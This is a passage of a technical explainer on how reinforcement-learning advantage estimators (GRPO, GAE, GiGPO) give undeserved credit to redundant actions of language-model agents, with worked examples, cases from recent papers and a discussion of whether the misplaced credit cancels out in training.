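# Credit inheritance in reinforcement learning: how redundant actions gain positive advantage from a later success

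## What an advantage is, and which actions count as redundant

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded a high reward. In many current applications, the reward arrives only once, at the end of a long attempt, and the training method must divide the credit for it among all the actions of that attempt. The usual methods do this crudely, so an action that contributed nothing can receive positive credit because the agent later did something else that made the attempt succeed. "Credit inheritance" is a name for this effect.

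*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to fetch some clothes. It goes to a cabinet, opens it, walks to the bathroom, walks back to the cabinet and takes the clothes. The task succeeds, although the trip to the bathroom and back did not help. When the final reward is the only signal, the training update treats all five steps alike and makes each more likely, including the detour.

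Such steps seem to be common, at least in small models. In *ProAS* (2026), "unreasonable" actions make up 41.6 percent of the successful attempts of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 39.6 percent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The paper counts actions as "unreasonable" if they hinder the task, so these figures include damaging steps as well as useless ones. They also depend on step-by-step annotations of what is reasonable.

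The general problem is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Board games were a natural example for him, since a whole game of checkers yields only a win, a loss or a draw. The problem is larger for language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and received a single verdict at the end.

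"Credit inheritance" is a description, not a standard term. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses similar wording when it argues that redundant or harmful actions in a successful attempt "should not inherit positive credit". Other papers describe credit that a method broadcasts or misassigns. Wen and colleagues use "inheritance" for a labelling rule instead. Once they mark a step as redundant, they also mark the later steps that depended on it as redundant.

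### Values and advantages

A *state* is the situation in which the agent acts. For a language-model agent, it is roughly the task, everything that has happened so far and the condition of whatever the agent is working on. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A *rollout*, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one complete attempt at a task by the current policy. The *return* is the total reward of a rollout from a given step on, with later rewards counting for less if the designer applies a discount.

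Two averages follow from these. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy makes all the choices from there on. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and the policy makes the choices after that. Their difference is the *true advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the advantage as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than "the policy's default behavior". V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's choices, so the advantages in any state add up to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. An action that the policy always takes in a given state therefore has a true advantage of exactly zero, whatever it accomplishes.

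Advantages matter for training because of the policy gradient, the rule by which many methods adjust a policy. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters and J(θ) for its expected return. The direction in which J rises fastest is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where E is the average over rollouts and the sum runs over the steps t of a rollout. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes the action taken at step t more likely. The rule multiplies that change by the action's advantage. Actions that did better than the policy's average become more probable, actions that did worse become less probable, and an action with zero advantage gets no push of its own (though a network shares its parameters among all its choices, so its probability may still drift).

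Nobody knows the true advantages in a realistic task, so training must use an *advantage estimate* computed from sampled rollouts. The crudest estimate is the return itself. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate makes every action in a successful rollout more likely and has no effect after a failure. It is also very noisy because, as Schulman and colleagues point out, the effect of one action is mixed with the effects of earlier and later actions, and the noise grows with the length of the rollout.

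A *baseline* is a reference value that the method subtracts from the return to reduce the noise. The update then depends on how far the return was above or below expectation. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action in question. A *critic* is a learned model that predicts the expected return from a state, and its prediction can serve as a baseline that changes from step to step.

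Most of what follows needs only two advantage estimators. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. It samples several rollouts of the same prompt, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage estimate. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, uses a critic and sums its prediction errors from the current step onwards, with weights that decay by a factor set by a parameter λ (lambda). Credit inheritance is possible in GRPO, and in GAE whenever λ is above zero, because events after an action affect its estimate.

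### A program repair with known values

To distinguish misplaced credit from deserved credit, we need an example where the true advantages are known. A very small one is enough. In ours, an agent has to repair a program.

1. It either re-reads a file that it has already read (probability 0.5) or goes on without doing so (0.5).
2. It writes either the right fix (0.4) or a wrong one (0.6). These probabilities are the same whether or not it has re-read the file.
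3. It submits the program, always. The tests pass only with the right fix, and then the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

There is no discount, and steps cost nothing.

Real agents also re-read material they have already seen. *TraceLite* (2026), a paper on shortening the records of software agents, describes an agent working on an issue in Django, a web framework. The agent edits two regular expressions and receives the diff, a listing of the changed lines. Two steps later, having edited nothing in between, it asks for the diff again and gets the same lines. In that same step it also tries to run the tests and learns of a new configuration error, so only part of the step was redundant. Across the trajectories in the paper, 41.75 percent of observations overlap with at least one other observation in the same trajectory. Looking again at known material is clearly common for such agents, although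 overlap does not prove that a step was useless, and the paper is concerned with the length of the record, not the reward.

The values in the repair example are easiest to work out backwards. After the right fix, submission is certain and the tests pass, so the value is 1. After a wrong fix the tests fail, so the value is 0. Before the fix, the agent has a 0.4 chance of reaching the value 1 and a 0.6 chance of reaching the value 0:

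V(before the fix) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

Both options at the first step, re-reading and not re-reading, have an action value of 0.4. The value at the start is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the true advantage of each option is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

| Action | Q | V | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read the file | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Go on without re-reading | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Write the right fix | 1 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
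| Write a wrong fix | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Submit after the right fix | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Submit after a wrong fix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a rollout where the agent re-reads the file, writes the right fix and submits, the true advantages are 0, +0.6 and 0. The fix accounts for the full 0.6 by which the return of 1 exceeded the 0.4 expected at the start. Re-reading would also have a true advantage of 0 in a rollout that fails, because a true advantage is an average over everything that might follow the action. An estimate computed from one rollout depends on what followed in that rollout, and when it is above zero for re-reading, it assigns re-reading some of the credit for the fix.

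### Redundant, harmful, exploratory and necessary actions

An action is *redundant* if skipping it would not change the chance of success. Re-reading the file is redundant because the chance is 0.4 either way.

A *harmful* action lowers the chance of success. In the repair example, the wrong fix lowers it from 0.4 to 0, and no successful rollout can contain a harmful action because the agent never gets a second try. Real agents do get second tries, so one that breaks a file, notices and restores it may still finish the task. If it does, an estimator that rewards the whole rollout also rewards breaking the file.

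An *exploratory* action gains information. It is easy to confuse with a redundant action because it may also leave the program unchanged, but the information can affect what the agent does next. If the agent had never read the file, and reading it raised the probability of the right fix from 0.4 to 0.7, the value at the start would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, and reading would have a true advantage of +0.15. *TRIAGE* emphasizes this distinction, arguing that training which suppresses exploration teaches the agent to act before it has the information to act well. Some obvious tests for usefulness also fail on exploratory actions. Wen and colleagues judge a step by replaying the rollout without it, but they exempt steps that only gather information, because the later actions in a replay are already fixed and removing such a step cannot change them.

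A *necessary* action is one without which this particular episode would have failed. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues base their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, on a similar question, which is whether the agent would still have reached the reward if it had acted differently. Necessity describes one finished episode, whereas redundancy and harm concern probabilities, so the categories can overlap. Opening the cabinet may be both exploratory and necessary. Submitting the repaired program is necessary, but its true advantage is zero because the policy always submits at that point. A zero advantage therefore doesn't prove that an action was redundant. The right fix, by contrast, is both necessary and *decisive*, meaning that it changes the chance of success by a large amount.

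In the clothes example, if we delete only the walk back from the bathroom, the agent is in the wrong room when it tries to take the clothes, so the walk back was necessary given the earlier detour. But if we delete both walks, the task succeeds. Wen and colleagues count both as redundant, which seems sensible, though we can only see that the walk back is redundant by considering the two walks together.

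*TRIAGE* also has four classes but divides actions differently: decisive progress, useful exploration, "no-progress" and "regression". Walking through a room without achieving anything counts as no-progress. Repeatedly inspecting something already known counts as regression, as do wrong edits and wrong purchases. Re-reading a known file would also be regression, so any result for that class mixes idle repetition with actual damage.

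### What redundancy depends on

Whether an action is redundant depends first on the state. Re-reading a file is redundant while its contents are unchanged and still available to the agent. If another process has changed the file, or the earlier text has dropped out of the language model's context window, re-reading the file gives the agent information it doesn't have.

Whether an action is redundant also depends on the policy, because the chance of success depends on what the agent does next. One model may write the same fix whether or not it re-reads the file. Another may do better with the relevant lines fresh in its context, or worse with the clutter. If re-reading lowered the probability of the right fix from 0.4 to 0.35, the value at the start would be 0.375 and re-reading would have a true advantage of −0.025, so it would be slightly harmful. *ProAS* argues that clutter does have this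 effect, so the exact zero in the repair example is an idealization. Zhang stresses that a different reference action, or a different policy for the remaining steps, defines a different quantity of credit. Redundancy compares an action with skipping it, while the true advantage compares it with the policy's average. The two agree about re-reading only because the agent's one alternative at that step is to skip it.

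Finally, the advantage of a redundant action depends on whether extra steps reduce the return. In the repair example there is no step penalty or discount, so the correct credit for re-reading is exactly zero. If each action instead reduced the reward by 0.01, re-reading would be worth 0.01 less than going on without it. Since the agent does each half the time, the true advantages would be −0.005 for re-reading and +0.005 for skipping it. A discount would also lower the advantage of re-reading, because the extra step delays the reward. An engineer who pays for computing time has good reason to call re-reading wasteful even when it does not harm the repair.

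## Working out how much credit a redundant action receives

Suppose that in the repair example the agent re-reads the file, writes the right fix and submits. The return is 1, and the true advantages of the three steps are 0, +0.6 and 0. We can compare these with the advantages that the usual estimators give. We assume that every average equals its true value, as it nearly would with a very large number of rollouts, so any misplaced credit comes from how the estimator divides credit rather than from sampling error in the baseline.

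### One average for the whole prompt

The simplest baseline is the average return over all rollouts of the same prompt. The agent succeeds four times in ten, so the baseline is 0.4, and every step of the successful rollout receives

1 − 0.4 = 0.6

An advantage of 0.6 is right for the fix but 0.6 too high for the other two steps. The estimator assigns the same 0.6 to each of the three steps. If the agent had re-read the file five times before fixing it, the estimator would have assigned 0.6 to seven steps, and the total credit for re-reading would have been 3 instead of 0.6. In a failed rollout, every step receives 0 − 0.4 = −0.4.

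GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the returns. For rollout i in a group of G rollouts, the advantage estimate is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

and every token of the rollout receives it. When the return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which here is √0.24 ≈ 0.49. Re-reading therefore receives 0.6 / 0.49 ≈ +1.22 in a success and −0.4 / 0.49 ≈ −0.82 in a failure, and so do the other steps.

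The division doesn't change how the steps of one rollout compare with each other, but it makes the credit for a redundant step depend more strongly on the difficulty of the task. The formula simplifies to √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. Re-reading is equally useless whether the agent succeeds one time in ten or nine times in ten, but in the first case it receives +3 in a success and −0.33 in a failure, and in the second it receives +0.33 and −3.

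In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) discuss a related problem called "difficulty bias", in which very easy and very hard tasks, whose outcomes hardly vary, produce disproportionately large updates. They also try dividing by 1, which gives 0.6 again in our example. If all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every return equals the mean and no step receives credit.

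### A critic that predicts the return at each step

A prompt-level average ignores everything that happens during a rollout, whereas a critic's prediction changes as the agent makes progress. GAE starts from the critic's prediction error at each step. If rₜ is the reward at step t, γ the discount and V̂(s) the critic's prediction for state s, the error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

It is positive when the situation after the step is better than the critic predicted before it. The advantage estimate adds the later errors to the step's own, with weights that shrink:

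Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ = 0, the advantage estimate includes only the step's own error. When λ = 1 and there is no discount, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and the estimate equals the return from step t onwards minus V̂(sₜ).

Suppose that the critic is exact and there is no discount. It predicts 0.4 at the start, 0.4 after the re-reading and 1 after the right fix. Submission ends the episode and brings the reward, and no further return follows. The errors are

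- re-reading: 0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0
- the right fix: 0 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.6
- submission: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0

Only the fix has a non-zero error, and the sum carries that error back to the earlier step. Submission receives an advantage of 0 and the fix receives 0.6. Re-reading receives its own error of 0 plus λ times the fix's 0.6, which is 0.6 at λ = 1, 0.57 at λ = 0.95 and 0 at λ = 0. In a failed rollout, the wrong fix has an error of −0.4, so re-reading receives −0.38 at λ = 0.95.

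The credit shrinks slowly with distance. If the fix comes 20 steps after the re-reading, the re-reading receives 0.6 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.215 at λ = 0.95, more than a third of what the fix itself receives. The credit is about 0.49 at λ = 0.99 and about 0.07 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1, the re-reading receives the full 0.6 at any distance. If an implementation applies the decay to every token instead of every action, 100 tokens between the re-reading and the fix reduce the credit to less than 0.004 at λ = 0.95.

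At λ = 1, submission receives 0, which matches its true advantage even though the rollout would have earned nothing without it. The useless re-reading wrongly receives 0.6, because the prediction before it was 0.4 and the estimator credits it with everything that later raised the return to 1. An exact critic stops credit for the fix from reaching later actions, but keeping it from earlier actions requires a lower λ.

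With λ set to 0 and an exact critic, re-reading receives exactly 0 credit, but other steps may still receive credit for luck. Suppose one test is unreliable, so the right fix passes only nine times in ten. The exact prediction after the fix is then 0.9, so submission has an error of +0.1 when the tests pass and −0.9 when they fail, although its true advantage is 0.

### What an inaccurate critic does

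Real critics are inaccurate, and a low λ makes the estimate depend heavily on them. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.5 after the re-reading, perhaps because re-reading happened to come before several early successes, then re-reading has a prediction error of +0.1. At λ = 0, re-reading receives that +0.1 in every rollout, including failed ones. At λ = 1, the mistake cancels out because the same wrong prediction lowers the error of the fix from 0.6 to 0.5, so re-reading receives 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 in a successful rollout. Schulman and colleagues introduced λ as a compromise between noise from later events and bias from an inaccurate critic.

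A worse critic might predict 0.4 until the end of the episode, whether or not the fix is right. The only non-zero error would then be at submission. At λ = 0, submission would receive the whole 0.6 and the fix nothing. At λ = 0.95, submission would receive 0.6, the fix 0.57 and re-reading 0.54. At λ = 1, all three would receive 0.6, so a critic that has learned only the average success rate would be no better than the prompt-level baseline.

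There is some evidence that a learned value predictor can fail to distinguish a redundant action from a useful one in practice. To compare with its own method, *TRIAGE* trained a small value predictor on rollout outcomes and added the change in its prediction at each step to the GRPO advantage. In WebShop, an agent may select a colour and then click the same colour again. The second click leaves the page almost unchanged, so the predictor has nearly the same training target for both clicks and, according to the paper, credits them nearly alike. Adding the predictor's term raised the success rate by 5.6 points in ALFWorld but by only 0.7 points in WebShop, which is within the variation between runs. The predictor was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so a stronger critic might distinguish the two clicks.

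### Comparing rollouts that pass through the same state

Feng and colleagues propose Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which obtains a baseline for each state without training a critic. The method relies on rollouts of the same task often revisiting the same situation, such as the same web page or room. It samples a group of rollouts, finds identical states among them, and collects every action the agent took from each of these states. It then compares the returns that followed those actions.

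The calculation has two parts. The episode advantage A^E is the GRPO estimate, with either the standard deviation or 1 as the divisor F. The step advantage A^S uses the discounted return from step t onwards, Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, and compares it with the other returns from the same state:

A^S = (Rₜ − mean of all returns from that state) / F

The divisor is again 1 or a standard deviation, this time of the returns from that state. The final estimate is A = A^E + ωA^S, where the weight ω is 1 in the paper's experiments.

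In the repair example, the average return from the starting state is 0.4. With F = 1 and no discount, re-reading in the successful rollout has a step advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and so does the fix. Submission has a step advantage of 0, because every rollout that reaches it with the right fix has a return of 1. These step advantages are the same as those of GAE at λ = 1, with the average over matching states replacing the critic. Adding the episode advantage of 0.6 gives totals of 1.2 for re-reading, 1.2 for the fix and 0.6 for submission. Under GiGPO, submission therefore receives less credit than the other two steps, but re-reading still receives as much as the fix.

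*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by noting that GiGPO averages several returns to estimate the value of a *state* but uses only one to estimate the value of an *action*. A larger group therefore improves the state estimate but leaves the action estimate as noisy as before. If we averaged the returns of all the rollouts in which the agent re-read the file, we would get 0.4, and the advantage would be 0.

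Here are the estimates for the successful rollout together, using an exact critic for GAE and F = 1 for GiGPO:

| Estimator | Re-read | Right fix | Submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Return minus prompt average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| GAE, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GAE, λ = 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GAE, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GiGPO, step part only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
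| GiGPO, both parts | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With a discount, GiGPO can partly tell useful actions from useless ones within a successful rollout. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one rollout, the agent clicks the second item, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In another, it clicks "next page" and eventually fails. GiGPO ranks the first item above the second and the second above "next page", as we would want.

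The wrong click ranks below the right one only because more steps separate it from the reward. Suppose the discount is 0.95 and the purchase is the fourth action of the successful rollout. The return is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 after the wrong click, 0.95 after the right one and 0 after "next page". If these are the only three actions in the group, their mean return is about 0.602, and the step advantages are +0.255, +0.348 and −0.602. The wrong click receives almost three quarters as much credit as the right click, although the agent had to undo it before it could succeed.

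Discounting can also penalize a useful action. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy meat snacks in a "three meat" flavour. In two successful rollouts, it reached the same product page and correctly clicked that flavour. One rollout ended after 8 steps. In the other, the agent went back to browse more pages after the click and took 23 steps. Because of this later browsing, GiGPO gave the click an advantage of −1.51 in the long rollout, compared with +3.33 in the short one.

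GiGPO also needs states to recur. When Feng and colleagues trained a small model in ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of the step-level groups contained at least two occurrences throughout training. Early in training, more than a fifth of the groups had ten or more occurrences from only eight rollouts, so the agent must have returned to the same state within a single rollout, which is a sign of redundant behaviour. Where a state occurs only once, its step advantage is 0 and the action receives only the GRPO estimate. *TRIAGE* found GiGPO inapplicable to a question-answering task with web-style searches because each state included retrieved documents and almost never occurred twice.

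### Where the misplaced credit comes from

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the difference between a rollout's return and the average return μ into three parts. For an action a in state s, with no discount,

R − μ = [V(s) − μ] + A(s, a) + [R − Q(s, a)]

The first part is the *upstream state effect*, which is positive if earlier events had already made success more likely than average. The second is the true advantage of the action. The third is *downstream chance*, the difference between the actual return and the return expected after the action. The equation follows from adding and subtracting V and Q, so it holds for any policy and any task, but it does not give the sizes of the three parts.

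In the successful repair, the three steps receive the same total for three different reasons:

| Step | Upstream state effect | True advantage | Downstream chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Right fix | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Submit | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

When an action's true advantage is zero, only the first and third parts remain, and which one matters depends on when the action occurs. If the agent re-reads the file before the fix, the credit for re-reading is downstream chance. If it re-reads the file after the right fix, success is already certain, so all of the credit is an upstream state effect.

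A WebShop rollout in *TRIAGE* contains late redundant actions. The agent had to buy an item in a given size, shape and colour. It had chosen all three by its fifth action, but clicked the size, shape, colour and size again before buying the item with its tenth. After the purchase, it clicked the colour once more and "buy now" twice more. These last three clicks could not have affected the outcome, but GRPO gave them the same positive advantage as the purchase.

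An accurate baseline for each state would remove the credit for those three clicks, because the state's value is already as high as the return. More generally, subtracting V(s) instead of μ removes the upstream state effect. GAE estimates V(s) with a critic, and the step part of GiGPO estimates it from matching states, although GiGPO's episode part then brings the effect back. Neither baseline removes downstream chance. Lowering λ in GAE can reduce it, but makes the advantage depend more on the critic.

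The two unwanted parts can also outweigh a true advantage of the opposite sign, as Li and colleagues point out. In the earlier variant of the repair example, re-reading lowers the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.35 and has a true advantage of −0.025. In a successful rollout, downstream chance adds 1 − 0.35 = +0.65, which brings the estimate to +0.625. This has the wrong sign and 25 times the magnitude of the true advantage.

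Li and colleagues also calculate how much of the upstream state effect remains, on average, when the baseline is the mean of a finite group. In a group of G rollouts, the mean includes the rollout's own return, which multiplies the effect by (G − 1)/G. With eight rollouts, submission after the right fix would receive 0.525 instead of 0.6, so a small group reduces the error only slightly. They expect the effect to be large in long tasks, where one rollout may be searching the web at the same turn that another is running code, so comparing their returns reveals little about what either did at that turn.

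### Two recorded cases

Wang and colleagues give an example of misplaced credit in GiGPO from a household task in which the agent had to put a cooled pot on a stove. In four rollouts within one group of matching states, the agent cleaned the pot at the sink, which did not cool it. One of these rollouts succeeded because of what the agent did afterwards, and GiGPO gave the cleaning in that rollout an advantage of +4.13. The other three earned no reward, and the cleaning received −0.74 in each.

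These figures are normalized, so they are better compared with the +2.65 that GRPO gives to a lone success among eight rollouts than with the 0.6 in the repair example. The agent took the same action from the same state each time, so the gap between +4.13 and −0.74 comes from the rest of the rollouts, not from the merit of cleaning. The four estimates average about +0.48, but four cases are far too few to show whether the errors average out over training. Wang and colleagues use the example to argue for giving less weight to unreliable step advantages.

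*TRIAGE* describes a longer case from GRPO training in ALFWorld, where the task was to put a cool apple in a bin. The agent went to the fridge, opened it and found no apple. It then inspected the open fridge 15 times in a row, with the same result each time. After that it spent 12 steps on cabinets and countertops, several of them more than once, before it found an apple, cooled it in the fridge and put it in the bin. The rollout had 34 steps and counted as a success.

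Human annotators labelled 5 of the 34 steps as decisive progress, 8 as useful exploration, 1 as harmless but useless and 20 as repetitions that revealed nothing new. GRPO gave all 34 the same positive advantage, so the 15 fridge inspections together received three times as much credit, counted per action, as the five decisive steps. This rollout is one of six chosen to illustrate a range of behaviour, so it does not show how often such loops occur.

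We can estimate how GAE would have treated the loop if we assume that the critic's only prediction error came when the agent picked up the apple, 27 steps after the first inspection and 13 steps after the last. With λ = 0.95 and no discount, the first inspection would receive 25 percent as much credit as picking up the apple, and the last would receive 51 percent.

For GiGPO, suppose the method treats the open fridge as one state, no other rollout in the group reached it, and the discount is 0.95. The group then consists of the 15 inspections and the agent's decision to walk to a cabinet. All 16 actions led to the same success, so their returns differ only in how many steps remained before it. With F = 1, the step advantage rises from −0.10 for the first inspection to +0.11 for the last, and is +0.13 for leaving the fridge. The last six inspections have positive step advantages. If the agent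 succeeds at this task four times in ten, the episode advantage adds 0.6 to each figure, so the inspections receive between 0.50 and 0.71 and the decision to leave receives 0.73.

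## Deciding whether the misplaced credit changes what the agent learns

In the apple task, GRPO gave each of the 15 useless fridge inspections the same positive credit as the steps that completed the task. This may not teach the agent to inspect fridges, because the agent learns from the combined updates of many rollouts, and later updates could cancel earlier ones. People disagree about whether the misplaced credit still affects the policy once the updates are combined.

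Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this complaint in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, a model attempts a mathematics problem 100 times and gets the right answer three times. Training then makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns on the way to the solution. He called this "stupid and crazy", although he also thinks reinforcement learning improves on the imitation of human text that came before it. In *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training*, Yuan, Gong and colleagues (2025) call the fault "structural blindness" and object that a single advantage per rollout "gives redundant actions the same learning signal as pivotal ones".

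The opposing view is that the misplaced credit is only noise. A redundant action also appears in failed rollouts, where it receives undeserved blame, and over many rollouts the credit and blame cancel. The critics partly agree, since Karpathy calls the misplaced credit "noise" and Yuan and colleagues complain that uniform credit inflates the variance of the updates. Noise slows learning but does not push it in a consistent direction, so the fault is systematic only if some of the misplaced credit remains after averaging.

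### Why the credit cancels on average

In the repair example, with the prompt average as the baseline, re-reading receives +0.6 in the 40 percent of rollouts that succeed and −0.4 in the 60 percent that fail. Its average credit is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0

This is no accident of the numbers. Take any state s, and let c be an amount of credit that is the same whichever action the agent takes there. The policy gradient multiplies credit by ∇ log π(a | s), so the average effect of c on the policy is

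Σₐ π(a | s) · c · ∇ log π(a | s) = c · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = c · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = c · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Their sum is fixed, so a bonus given to every action in a state can't make all of them more likely. This is why subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

The proof shows that neither unwanted part of a rollout's credit changes the average policy update. The upstream state effect is fixed before the agent acts, so it is the same for every action and serves as a constant c. Downstream chance averages to zero for each action, because Q is defined as the average return after that action. Only the true advantage remains, so an estimator can give the wrong credit to nearly every step of every rollout and still move the policy in the right direction on average.

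Redundant steps that come after the decisive action look like a counterexample. Suppose that after the right fix the agent re-reads the file once more half the time and otherwise submits at once. Success is already certain, so this second re-reading receives +0.6 in every rollout and never any blame. But submitting at once also receives +0.6 in every rollout. If a single parameter controls the choice and the odds are even, ∇ log π is +0.5 when the agent re-reads and −0.5 when it doesn't, and the average push is

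0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0

In this case the credit cancels between the two options, without any failures.

GRPO differs slightly from the setting of the proof because the group's mean and standard deviation both include the rollout's own return. Including it in the mean only shrinks the expected update by the factor (G − 1)/G. Including it in the standard deviation has a less simple effect, but the expected updates for a redundant action still cancel. If returns have the same distribution whether or not the agent re-reads, then so do the normalized returns, and the expected update favors neither option.

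We can now test a stronger claim. Li and colleagues warn that upstream effects and downstream chance can produce "incorrect or even reversed policy updates". For a single rollout this is true, as we saw when the slightly harmful re-reading received +0.625 in a success. But that agent succeeds only 35 percent of the time after re-reading, and in a failure re-reading receives −0.375. The average is

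0.35 × 0.625 + 0.65 × (−0.375) = −0.025

which is exactly the true advantage. About a third of the rollouts with re-reading push the policy the wrong way, and push hard, but the rest outweigh them. The bias that Li and colleagues calculate for groups with different starting states also depends only on the state, so it too drops out of the expected gradient. An advantage estimate can be biased while the gradient built from it is not.

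An inaccurate critic is an exception, because more rollouts do not remove the credit that results from its error unless they also correct the critic. In the earlier example, the critic predicted 0.5 after the re-reading instead of the correct 0.4. Averaged over successes and failures, the re-reading then receives a credit of 0.1 × (1 − λ), which is 0.1 at λ = 0 and 0.005 at λ = 0.95.

The proof applies to an exact average over rollouts from the current policy. Real training uses a few rollouts at a time, some of them from earlier versions of the policy, and alters the credit before applying it.

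### Luck in small groups

Suppose that the agent attempts the repair eight times. It re-reads the file in four of the rollouts, and three of the eight succeed, two of them with re-reading. The group's mean return is 0.375, so a success earns 0.625 and a failure −0.375. The total for re-reading is

2 × 0.625 + 2 × (−0.375) = +0.5

and the total for going on without it is −0.5. This update will make re-reading more likely, purely by luck. With four re-readers and three successes, the possible totals are:

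| Successes that included re-reading | Probability | Total credit for re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | −1.5 |
| 1 | 43% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 43% | +0.5 |
| 3 | 7% | +1.5 |

The average is zero, but no single outcome is. Every such group pushes the agent either towards re-reading or away from it.

Over many groups these pushes form a random walk. If the policy stayed the same, the total for re-reading after 100 such groups would typically be about 7 in one direction or the other. The right fix gains 3 × 0.625 = 1.875 in each group, or about 188 in all, so the noise is about 4 percent of the signal. After 10,000 groups it would be about 0.4 percent, because the noise grows with the square root of the number of groups while the signal grows in proportion to it. The agent therefore learns the fix long before chance could much change how often it re-reads. But once it always succeeds, all the returns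 in a group are equal and the updates stop, so the agent keeps whatever tendency it has picked up by then.

Luck does more damage when the agent learns from it in steps that are too large. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this with bandits, tasks with a single choice between options called arms. In one bandit, the better arm gave a reward of 1 and the worse arm 0. With the baseline set to −1, the arms earned credit of 2 and 1. Because both were positive, the agent became more likely to repeat whichever arm it had just tried. The expected gradient was still correct, but in 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent of the runs ended up on the worse arm, with more failures at larger steps. An agent that happened to choose the worse arm several times in a row became so likely to choose it again that it hardly ever sampled the better one.

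Chung and colleagues call this "committal" behaviour and showed that variance alone does not explain it. On a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared two baselines that gave the gradient the same variance. Some runs settled on the 0.7 arm with the lower baseline, while all 15 runs found the best arm with the higher one. They used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the action's probability and so makes very large updates for rare actions. For the ordinary policy gradient on the two-armed task, they proved a convergence result instead, so their failure rates do not carry over directly to training language models.

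GRPO's group mean approximates the state value at the start of the task, and a value baseline did well in these experiments. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that a value baseline can guarantee that the natural policy gradient converges to an optimal policy. This is some reassurance about actions that affect reward, but not about re-reading, because in the repair example a policy that always re-reads is as good as one that never does. If the agent learns to always re-read by chance, no difference in reward will lead it to stop.

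### Random rewards and the dispute over clipping

Replacing the reward with a coin toss gives an unusually clean test for a systematic effect. No action then affects the reward, so the expected gradient is zero everywhere. If training still pushes a behaviour in the same direction run after run, the misplaced credit is not cancelling out.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment for a different purpose in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. The gains were similar when the probability of a reward was 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. When it was 0, nothing changed, because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero.

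They also measured directly how often the model wrote Python code in its answers, although it had no means of running it. The share was 65 percent before training and above 90 percent after training with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. But random rewards contain no information about that difference, so they cannot have taught the model to write more code.

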